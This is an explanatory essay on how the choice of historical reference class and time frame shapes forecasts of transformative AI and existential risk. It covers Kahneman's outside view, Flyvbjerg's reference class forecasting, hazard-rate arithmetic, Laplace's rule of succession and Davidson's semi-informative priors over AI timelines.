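# How the choice of historical timescale and reference class shifts judgments of AI risk

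## What a forecast takes from the past

Forecasters of AI risk try to estimate when artificial intelligence will transform the world and how likely the result is to be disastrous. Their central term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They have no earlier case to study, so they compare it with earlier machines, the long record of economic growth, species that displaced other species, or the decades in which researchers tried and failed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Their estimates depend on both the comparison they choose and how far back they look.

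Two people can agree on every fact about current AI systems and still disagree about what AI will do, and they may not realize that this is because they are drawing on different periods of history. One compares AI with machines of the last two centuries, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. Those machines took decades to spread and people stayed in charge of them throughout, so she expects AI to bring gradual change under human control. The other looks at the ten thousand years since farming began, over which economic growth has sped up enormously. Another jump in speed would fit that record, so he expects AI to cause one.

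Real forecasters divide in a similar way. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the spring of 2023, in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people who have forecast short-range events accurately in tournaments), and eleven were domain experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet the median sceptic gave only a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The median concerned participant gave 20%,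 about 170 times as much.

Part of the gap came from the groups' different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents. Among other differences, the concerned group put more trust in long theoretical arguments, and the two groups disagreed about how well society would respond to danger. The study therefore does not isolate the effect of the historical comparison. It does show that people can agree that powerful AI will arrive and still disagree widely about what happens next.

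### Arrival, spread and catastrophe

A comparison with the past can help us judge when transformative AI will arrive, how fast its effects will spread, or how likely it is to end in catastrophe. A comparison that helps with one of these questions may be useless for another. The decades that factories took to adopt electric motors are relevant to how fast AI's effects will spread, but not to when AGI will arrive, because adoption starts only once an invention exists. The long run of failed attempts to build AGI is somewhat relevant to when it will arrive, but not to what happens afterwards. The extinction of the mammoth may be relevant to the likelihood of catastrophe, but can't be used to estimate when AGI will arrive.

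The well-known dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in 2025, is mainly about the longer run. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues for much slower change. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides mostly agreed about the next few years. They expected AI to soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, and to matter at least as much as the internet. Beyond that, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow earlier general-purpose technologies (technologies used across most of the economy, such as electricity), with slow adoption as the main limit on the pace of change. The *AI 2027* team expect AI to take over AI research and improve itself, a loop that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly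 Abnormal Technology* placed two to ten years away.

The arrival of advanced AI is hard to separate from its spread, though. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AGI depends on a system's environment as well as on the system, and that building it will take a feedback loop with the real world. If they are right, slow adoption also delays arrival, and the history of electricity is relevant to both. Unlike AGI, which is defined by what software can do, transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so it cannot arrive until those effects have spread to some extent.

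Forecasts of catastrophe have the least historical evidence to draw on. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that such empirical evidence is, fortunately, scarce, and that experts often fall back on their best guesses.

### The inside view and the outside view

The vocabulary for all this comes from psychology, and from the much smaller problem of predicting when a project will be finished. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel on judgment and decision making. He and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and a LessWrong post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reprints it. After about a year of work, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months the team still needed to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30.

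He then asked a team member who was an expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had tried to write a curriculum where none existed, and to say how long they had taken from the same stage. After a long silence, the expert said that about 40% of them had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He could name no advantage the present team had over those teams, and thought it slightly below average. The team dropped the subject and carried on. It finished some eight years later, having taken more than three times as long as the longest estimate its members had written down. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that hardly anyone used the curriculum.

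The teams that the expert recalled make up a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case to estimate a probability. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here 40% for giving up. A forecaster who works from such a record and ignores the details of the case at hand takes the outside view. Taking the inside view means working from the details and causes of the case, as the team did with its slips of paper. The expert could have taken the outside view as well, because he knew the record, but he did not use it until somebody asked him about it.

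Kahneman and Lovallo explain this by people's tendency to treat each problem as unique, neglecting the statistics of the past and anchoring their predictions on plans and scenarios. The anecdote is weak evidence for this, since it concerns one project and a base rate from one man's memory, but experiments also support it. When researchers asked new college students how they would do compared with others in their major, the students expected on average to do better than 84% of them, which cannot be true of the average student. Flyvbjerg reports that another group gave ratings 20% lower, though still overconfident, after researchers first asked them about their own and their peers' entrance scores.

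The terms have since picked up other meanings. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that some people use "inside view" for the opinion a person reaches before considering what others think, and others use it for a first-person perspective. Because of this confusion, some writers have proposed dropping both terms. In forecasting, the useful contrast is still between the details of a case and the record of similar cases.

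### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for construction budgets, called reference class forecasting. It has three steps, which he illustrates with roads:

1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 projects.
2. Work out how the outcomes were distributed. Costs ran over by 10% or less on 40% of the roads, and by 32% or less on 80% of them.
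3. Place the new project in that distribution. A planner with a £100 million estimate who will accept a 20% risk of overspending adds 32% and budgets £132 million. One who will accept a 50% risk adds 15% and budgets £115 million.

The choice of class can change a forecast substantially. Rail projects overran by more than roads, so a planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrun has to add 57% to a rail estimate but only 32% to a road estimate. Flyvbjerg's list puts guided buses on wheels under roads and guided buses on tracks under rail. A £100 million guided bus scheme therefore needs a budget of £132 million if it runs on wheels and £157 million if it runs on tracks. That may be the right way to divide the schemes, but the calculation can't show whether it is. Philosophers call this general difficulty the reference class problem.

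Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for new government-sponsored transport proposals, and Denmark soon followed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive results, with some exceptions. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. In Iceland, the road administration's existing forecasts were good enough that a researcher saw no clear reason to switch, and a long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement. In research on 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate when researchers matched projects on more properties, but each extra property left fewer cases in the class and made the result less reliable.

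For forecasters, AI is more like fusion power than like roads. Nobody had built a fusion power plant when engineers began estimating the cost of one, so Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity as the reference class. Forecasters of transformative AI have to do something like this, but there is little agreement on which past events were similarly novel. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

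Reference class forecasting became known largely for correcting planners who were too optimistic about their own projects, so its users had a fair idea which way to adjust forecasts. Even for such projects, Cantarelli and colleagues found some studies in which estimators had been too pessimistic. With AI risk, nobody knows in advance whether the typical forecaster is too alarmed or too calm.

### Time frames and hazard rates

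Kahneman also chose a starting point when he asked the expert how long other teams had taken from the stage his own team had reached, rather than from the day they began. A time frame consists of a start date, an end date and a unit of time, and changing any of them can change a forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked their participants about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of harms that included major population decline and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was now 30% and the concerned group's 40%, which almost closed the earlier gap of 170 to one. The change cannot be attributed to the longer period alone, because the question also covered more harms.

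To compare forecasts over different periods, forecasters use a hazard rate: the probability that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate is *h* a year and stays constant. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, since each year has to pass safely in turn. The chance that the event happens at some point in those *n* years is whatever remains:

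1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

At 0.1% a year over a century, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because an event can happen for the first time only once. The error is much larger over a thousand years, where multiplying gives 100% and the correct figure is 63%.

That 0.1% comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which used it as an assumed yearly chance of human extinction in a modelling exercise, not as an estimate of the risk. In 2016 a report from the Global Priorities Project mistakenly presented it as an estimate. Fortune (2016) correctly converted the figure to 9.5% a century and told its readers that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) traces the mistake, which the project acknowledged and corrected.

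Long forecasts are also very sensitive to the assumption that the rate is constant and known. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of lasting another ten thousand years is below 1 in 20,000. But suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. Over one century, this uncertainty makes little difference, since the forecaster's estimate of the risk is 4.8%, and using the average of the two rates gives 4.9%. Over ten thousand years, the forecaster gives humanity a 45% chance of survival, while using the average rate gives less than 1%.

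The same arithmetic helps check the sceptics' forecasts in the 2023 study. At a constant yearly rate, their 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years, but they gave 30%. Either they expected the danger to rise steeply after 2100, or most of that 30% consisted of harms short of existential catastrophe.

### Cases missing from the record

A base rate is only as reliable as the list of cases behind it. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from a record that includes only the cases that lasted. Suppose Kahneman had looked up the history of every new curriculum in a library instead of asking the expert. He would have correctly learned that such projects take seven to ten years, but also concluded that all of them succeed, because the 40% that were abandoned left no curriculum for the library to keep.

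### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many benchmarks that were hard for AI in 2025 no longer are. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, some of them decades old. A year earlier, both sides in the Asterisk essay expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious. They also expected AI to keep failing at some tasks that people find simple, and that forecast has held up better so far.

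## Why no comparison class is given by nature

Any event has many properties, and each property places it in a different class. Flyvbjerg's guided buses, for example, could count as roads or as rail. The reference class problem arises when an event belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has occurred at different rates in the two. The forecaster then has two probabilities for one event, and nothing about the event shows which to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025) formalize this definition in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*.

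The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, using an imaginary man called John Smith. Some of the classes Smith belongs to are nested, as Englishmen are within men and men within mammals. Venn thought this caused only mild trouble, since a forecaster can choose the smallest class that still has enough cases. Classes that overlap without one containing the other cause more trouble. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). We can't tell from these figures whether Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go there, because they are compatible with nearly all consumptive English people recovering in Madeira and with nearly all of them dying. Venn thought that in practice we would use the figure for consumptives, because Smith's lungs have more to do with his health than his birthplace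 does. That is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about causes that the statistics don't contain.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The best-known rule for choosing a reference class comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who said to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. A doctor who wants to know whether a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis will die should look at forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, and can use an X-ray to narrow the class further. Reichenbach justified the rule by counting successful bets. If an event happens half the time in a class, always betting on it wins 50% of the bets. If the class splits into equal halves, and the event happens a quarter of the time in the first half and three quarters of the time in the second, betting against it in the first half and for it in the second wins 75%.

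Narrowing a reference class makes its statistics less reliable because it leaves fewer cases. If an outcome occurred in half of 1,000 past cases, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. With ten cases it is about 31 points. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim 2020) takes the narrowing to its limit with the question of how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. Dictators seem a better class than either North Korean men or Kim's family, and dictators of small countries seem better still. An even closer match is dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme. That class fits Kim exactly, but he is its only member, so it provides no frequency from which to estimate his lifespan.

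Scholars have proposed ways around both difficulties. For the trade-off between a class's fit and its number of cases, Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, recommends model selection, a set of statistical methods that weigh a model's fit to the data against its complexity. Cheng was writing about courts, where lawyers can manipulate a statistic by choosing a convenient class. For classes that overlap, Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to collect data on the overlap. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, replies that forecasters can often estimate the overlap's frequency reasonably well from the two known frequencies. Either proposal may help someone valuing a house, who has plenty of sales to work from, but forecasters of transformative AI have only a handful of cases in most of their classes and none in the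 overlap.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects the main rival accounts of probability as well as the view that a probability is a frequency. People who define probability as the strength of the evidence for a claim have to decide which evidence to include, and people who define it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result have to decide how to describe the set-up. Someone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that such an account gives no guidance about what to believe. A forecaster who calls a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe personal can therefore avoid the problem only by giving up any claim that other people should act on the estimate.

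Hájek answers that an event has no single probability, only a probability given some description of it. The chance that a man dies given that he is forty, and the chance given that he is forty and has tuberculosis, are correct answers to different questions. This removes the apparent contradiction between classes but doesn't tell the man's doctor which figure to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

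### Seven classes for AI

The economist Robin Hanson treated advanced AI as the possible next member of a short series of jumps to faster growth. A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed a rival class, beliefs that a new world is coming, and alleged that none of them had ever come true. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set the two classes side by side in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". Manheim guessed at two further classes that Hanson and Yudkowsky might favour for AI's effects over ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention and reject others.

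| Class | What a forecaster might infer about AI | Who uses or mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to faster growth: animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Growth could speed up again with little warning | Hanson, quoted by Yudkowsky |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | The transformation will not happen | A commenter, cited by Yudkowsky |
| Supposedly game-changing technologies with little investment so far | Effects over ten years will be modest | Manheim, guessing at Hanson's view |
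| The evolution of intelligence, at the speed of recent computing | Abilities will keep rising fast | Manheim, guessing at Yudkowsky's view |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Change will be gradual and people will stay in control | Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* |
| Animal species that died out | Humans could die out too | The concerned forecasters of 2023; Narayanan and Kapoor reject it |
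| Accidents that killed many people | A worldwide accident is possible but rare | Narayanan and Kapoor reject it |

The class of growth jumps and the class of failed prophecies give opposite answers about the same prediction, and both have a flaw in how their cases were chosen. A list of only jumps can show their size and spacing, but not how often a promising development becomes one. The list of prophecies has a success rate of zero only if people who correctly expected a great change don't count as having believed in a new world. Class membership can also change quickly. AI belonged among technologies waiting for capital when Manheim wrote in 2020, but it has since drawn so much investment that it no longer does.

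### The quarrel over "the outside view"

Players of reference class tennis usually say that they are taking the outside view, a phrase that carries the authority of Kahneman's results. In October 2005, Hanson suggested applying the idea to technology in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a thread on a futurists' mailing list. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will be produced instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005) answered in the same thread that an outside view needs cases that are almost independent draws from the same source, like rolls of one die. He argued that comparisons with loosely similar events were only analogies, and that people tended to choose them after deciding on the answer. He concluded that there was no outside view to take on the arrival of AI. Hanson objected that Kahneman and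 Lovallo's article does not require such data.

They returned to the subject in June 2008, after Hanson published his series of growth jumps. *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. Whenever his opponent Phaecrinon points out a difference between death and sleep, Plato dismisses it as the inside view. Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman's cases were almost as alike as flips of one coin. He asks why a life should resemble a night's sleep and not a candle, which burns out and stays out. When two people each find their own class self-evident, they can't resolve their disagreement, but arguing about causes would let them test some of their claims.

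Phaecrinon's best example is the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no earlier landing to copy. They relied on detailed calculation, which is the inside view. He admits, though, that they understood their parts very precisely, and nobody understands AI systems that well. Plato ends by saying that people who reason about causes may only be agreeing on folly, and that the outside view could still do better. Yudkowsky leaves this unanswered. Hanson complained that he had received a parable instead of a plain reply. In a later exchange, Hanson called the two views ends of a continuum and said that the key issue was how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are.

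We can infer little about who was right from the outside view's success with late projects, because they are an unusually easy case. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, calls the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, an almost perfect example of the method's strength. Past projects are plentiful, forecasters can match them on features such as staff and budget, and the error has a known cause, human optimism. By contrast, Hanson's series of jumps has few members, and historians can roughly explain each one by events of its own time, so Armstrong thinks the pattern may be a coincidence. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread might explain the last three jumps. Armstrong does accept comparisons across very different eras when they concern human bias, such as the observation that things can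 change much faster than some people expect.

By 2021 the phrase covered far more than reference classes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed what he had heard people call by that name:

- forecasting from a reference class
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
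- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird
- starting from a prior, even one that comes from intuition alone

Kokotajlo listed things that people call the outside view and things that they call the inside view, and one model of AI timelines appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He did not object to the methods themselves, but thought that people were wrongly crediting other habits with the good record of reference class forecasting. He proposed that people drop both phrases and name the method they were using.

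Critics thought a ban went too far. One reviewer found the distinction useful and only wanted speakers to pause and say what they meant. Another saw a real division between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Naming the method seems the more useful habit, since a listener who hears "reference class" can ask which class and why.

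Yudkowsky doubted that new words would help. In a comment on the essay, he predicted that people would pick the class that gave the answer they wanted and call the result reference class forecasting. Under the test he proposed, a comparison is merely an analogy when the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. A loose class passes this test more easily than a tight one. Animal brains, farming and factories are so unlike one another that AI hardly stands out among them. Yudkowsky also set a stricter requirement, that the new case come from the same source as the old ones. Another commenter replied that even this is a matter of judgment. To predict how late your Christmas presents will be this year, you still have to decide whether to count the last ten years, your adult life or your whole life.

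### Disagreements that data can settle

With enough cases, forecasters can settle many disagreements of this kind without first agreeing on a class. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of returning within twelve weeks. Both models look accurate overall, yet they disagree about many patients. The hospital can proceed as follows:

1. Find the patients on whom the models differ by more than some chosen amount, say 5 percentage points.
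2. Divide them into those for whom model A gives the higher figure and those for whom model B does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare both models' average predictions for that group with the share of patients who in fact returned.
4. Correct whichever model is wrong, and start again.

The procedure works because the two averages for the group differ by more than 5 points, so at least one model must miss the true share by more than 2.5 points. Each correction makes a model more accurate, and since its error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop. In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 cases are enough to be 95% confident that the corrected models will agree to within 5 points on 95% of patients.

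The method depends on knowing what happened to a large group of patients, and even then the two models can give very different predictions for the same patient. The sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 disagree about one event with no recorded outcomes. They could use many short-range questions about AI to correct one another. But to apply the result to catastrophe, they would have to assume that skill at short-range questions extends to the long-range one, which is another choice of reference class.

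### Can governments use estimates of AI risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a political conclusion from the lack of a class. Their argument has these steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk must be able to justify its estimate of that risk to them.
2. Forecasters can justify an estimate with past frequencies, with a theory, or with a record of good judgment.
3. AI existential risk has no suitable reference class, so past frequencies are no help.
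4. Nobody has a theory good enough to supply the number.
5. Nobody has a relevant record of good judgment.
6. Governments should therefore not base policy on these estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about reference classes is weaker than it first sounds, because they call the lack of a class a matter of degree. Coin tosses have excellent classes and car accidents have good ones. A country leaving the euro has poor ones, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties, and human extinction from AI has worse. They say that extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. But a forecaster can split the risk into steps and look for evidence on each. The two camps of 2023, for instance, disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Splitting the risk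 narrows the problem, but there is still no good class for estimating the chance of losing control.

The contrast with asteroids is persuasive as far as theory is concerned. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable law connecting small failures to large ones. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI needs from that of the human brain, but these estimates rely on much shakier assumptions and have no bearing on whether people would keep control.

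That leaves judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts gave between 0.25% and 12% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that track records cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

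This claim goes too far for ordinary events. The habit barely affects an overall score because few of the events are rare, but someone could examine the low forecasts separately. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are suspect, because true chances of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. For extinction, the case they care about, nobody has 300 comparable events, so their conclusion holds. They also suspect that the estimates run high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make them. They find the reasons to suspect underestimates less persuasive, and set them aside because, they argue, those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof.

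The lack of a reference class removes a reason to believe low estimates of AI risk as well as high ones, so it doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an unexplained estimate of AI risk with a forecast that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. People would rightly dismiss the alien forecast, but they have evidence against it, since no aliens have landed and nobody has seen any on the way. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to build more powerful AI.

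The lack of a natural comparison class does support wide uncertainty. If a government gives 90% weight to the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and 10% weight to the concerned group's 20%, its overall probability is about 2.1%, more than 17 times the sceptics' figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the weights are guesses too. Still, a government that is unsure has no grounds for acting as though the lowest estimate were correct.

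They prefer to keep such numbers out of policy, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They want governments to choose measures that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also be good ones if the risk is high. The objection seems right. Reichenbach observed that anyone who has to act is betting on the future, and this applies to a government that leaves AI development alone.

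Another reader pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. With asteroids, they can start from the risk if nobody acts, because asteroids come whether people act or not. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that make it more powerful also try to make it controllable, as part of building a product people will buy.

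## When to start counting the years without AGI

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and nobody has succeeded. Someone who knew nothing else about AI could use that record to estimate the chance of success in the coming years. The forecaster would have to decide when the attempts began, what counts as one attempt, and how hard the task looked before anybody tried, even though the method seems to need only a count of failures and to avoid the dispute over which past events AGI resembles.

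### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance that a run of identical outcomes will continue. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the *N* days so far. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance was equally likely at the outset. Each sunrise makes the higher values more probable, and after *N* sunrises the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). After three days that is 80%, whereas dividing sunrises by days would give 100%, which is far too confident for such a short record. Laplace's formula is equivalent to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, before dividing sunrises by days.

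Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes a forecast based only on the roughly 60 years of failed attempts to build AGI. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years, so under Laplace's rule, the chance of another failure in 2021 was 65/66. The chance of failing every year through the end of 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That left about a 20% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

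*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in 2021 by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, argues that 20% is too high. At Dartmouth, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. The chance of success within ten years is 99% if each attempt lasts a month and 83% if each lasts two years. By 2021 this choice no longer mattered, since counting months also gives 20% by 2036, but the forecast was still too high because it had started from such an optimistic assumption.

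### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves unstated:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- **Virtual successes:** the number of imaginary successes added to the record. The more there are, the less each real failure changes the forecast. Laplace's rule adds one.
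- **Start date:** the point before which failures say little about later chances.
- **Trial:** what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

If the first trial has a 1/*X* chance of success, then after *n* failures the next trial has a chance of 1/(*X* + *n*/*v*), where *v* is the number of virtual successes. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which seems an overreaction, since 50 failures in a row are not surprising when each attempt has a 1% chance. With ten virtual successes, it barely moves, to 1/105. Davidson preferred values of *v* between a half and one.

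One virtual success makes the mathematics simple. The chance that the next trial fails is (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*), the chance that the one after it also fails is (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1), and so on. Multiplying *m* of these fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is whatever remains:

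*m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The table applies this to the 16 years from 2021 to 2036.

| First-trial probability | Start date | Failures by the end of 2020 | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 64 | 16/81 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 64 | 16/179 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 64 | 16/379 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1956 | 64 | 16/1079 | 1.5% |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 20 | 16/135 | 12% |

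Under the formula, if the first-trial probability is 1/*X*, the chance of success within *X* − 1 trials, before any failures, is exactly 50%. Choosing 1/300 therefore implies an even chance of AGI within 299 years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, mistakenly gives Davidson's preferred first-trial probability as 4%. A 4% probability would have meant an even chance of AGI by 1980.

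The formula gives little support to the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for so long. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, a forecaster who had seen no failures would give AGI a 1.6% chance over 16 years, and 64 failures only reduce that to 1.5%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures cut the chance from 94% to 20%. A long run of failures is strong evidence against having been very optimistic in 1956. But a forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must either have thought from the beginning that it would take many centuries or have other evidence.

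### Setting the odds from past technologies

Since the first-trial probability matters so much, the reference class problem comes back at this point. Davidson drew on four classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build.** Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. From this class he drew a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
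- **Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020.** If each had a high chance of success, we should expect several to arrive every decade, which seems unrealistic. This suggested a ceiling of about 1/100.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming two such events in history, and adjusting for the faster technological progress of recent times, Davidson got a ceiling of 1/130.
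- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year.

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

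The list of 11 successes suffers from survivorship bias, because it leaves out fields that failed or are still trying. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But suppose that for each success on the list, another field tried just as hard and has not yet succeeded. Only half of the 22 fields would then have succeeded, so the median time would be at least as long as the slowest success took. Davidson knew about this bias and tried to correct for it in his cautious estimate by using a first-trial probability of 1/300, which raises the median from 75 years to 299. That may be about right, but nobody can check without a list of the fields that haven't succeeded.

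### Choosing the start date

The year 1956 is a natural starting point, but counting could also start around 1945, when the first digital computers appeared, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols. It could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would automate all of it. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.4% if counting starts in 1945, 3.3% if it starts in 1650 and 0.2% if it starts in 5000 BC.

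The last figure is so low mainly because the calculation assumes that a year in the Bronze Age was as good an opportunity to build AGI as a year in the twentieth century. Davidson corrected for this by giving less weight to years with a smaller population, slower economic growth or slower technological progress. Depending on which of these measures he used, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast rose to between 4% and 5%. With this weighting, starting the count seven thousand years before 1956 instead of in 1956 cuts the forecast roughly in half, rather than by a factor of forty.

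Starting the count later raises the forecast. Around 2000, a billion dollars became enough to buy roughly as much computing power as the human brain is thought to have. If AGI needs that much, earlier attempts had little chance of succeeding, so their failure is weak evidence about later ones. Starting in 2000 raises the forecast from 9% to 12% when the first-trial probability is 1/100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% when it is 1/300, because a forecaster who expects a long wait learns less from early failures. The argument for 2000 depends on a theory of what AGI requires, so it brings the inside view into a method meant to avoid it.

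### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years worked by all AI researchers. He used percentages because he had little idea how much work AGI would take, even to the nearest factor of ten. He set the first-trial probability so that the forecast would match the one based on calendar years if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930.

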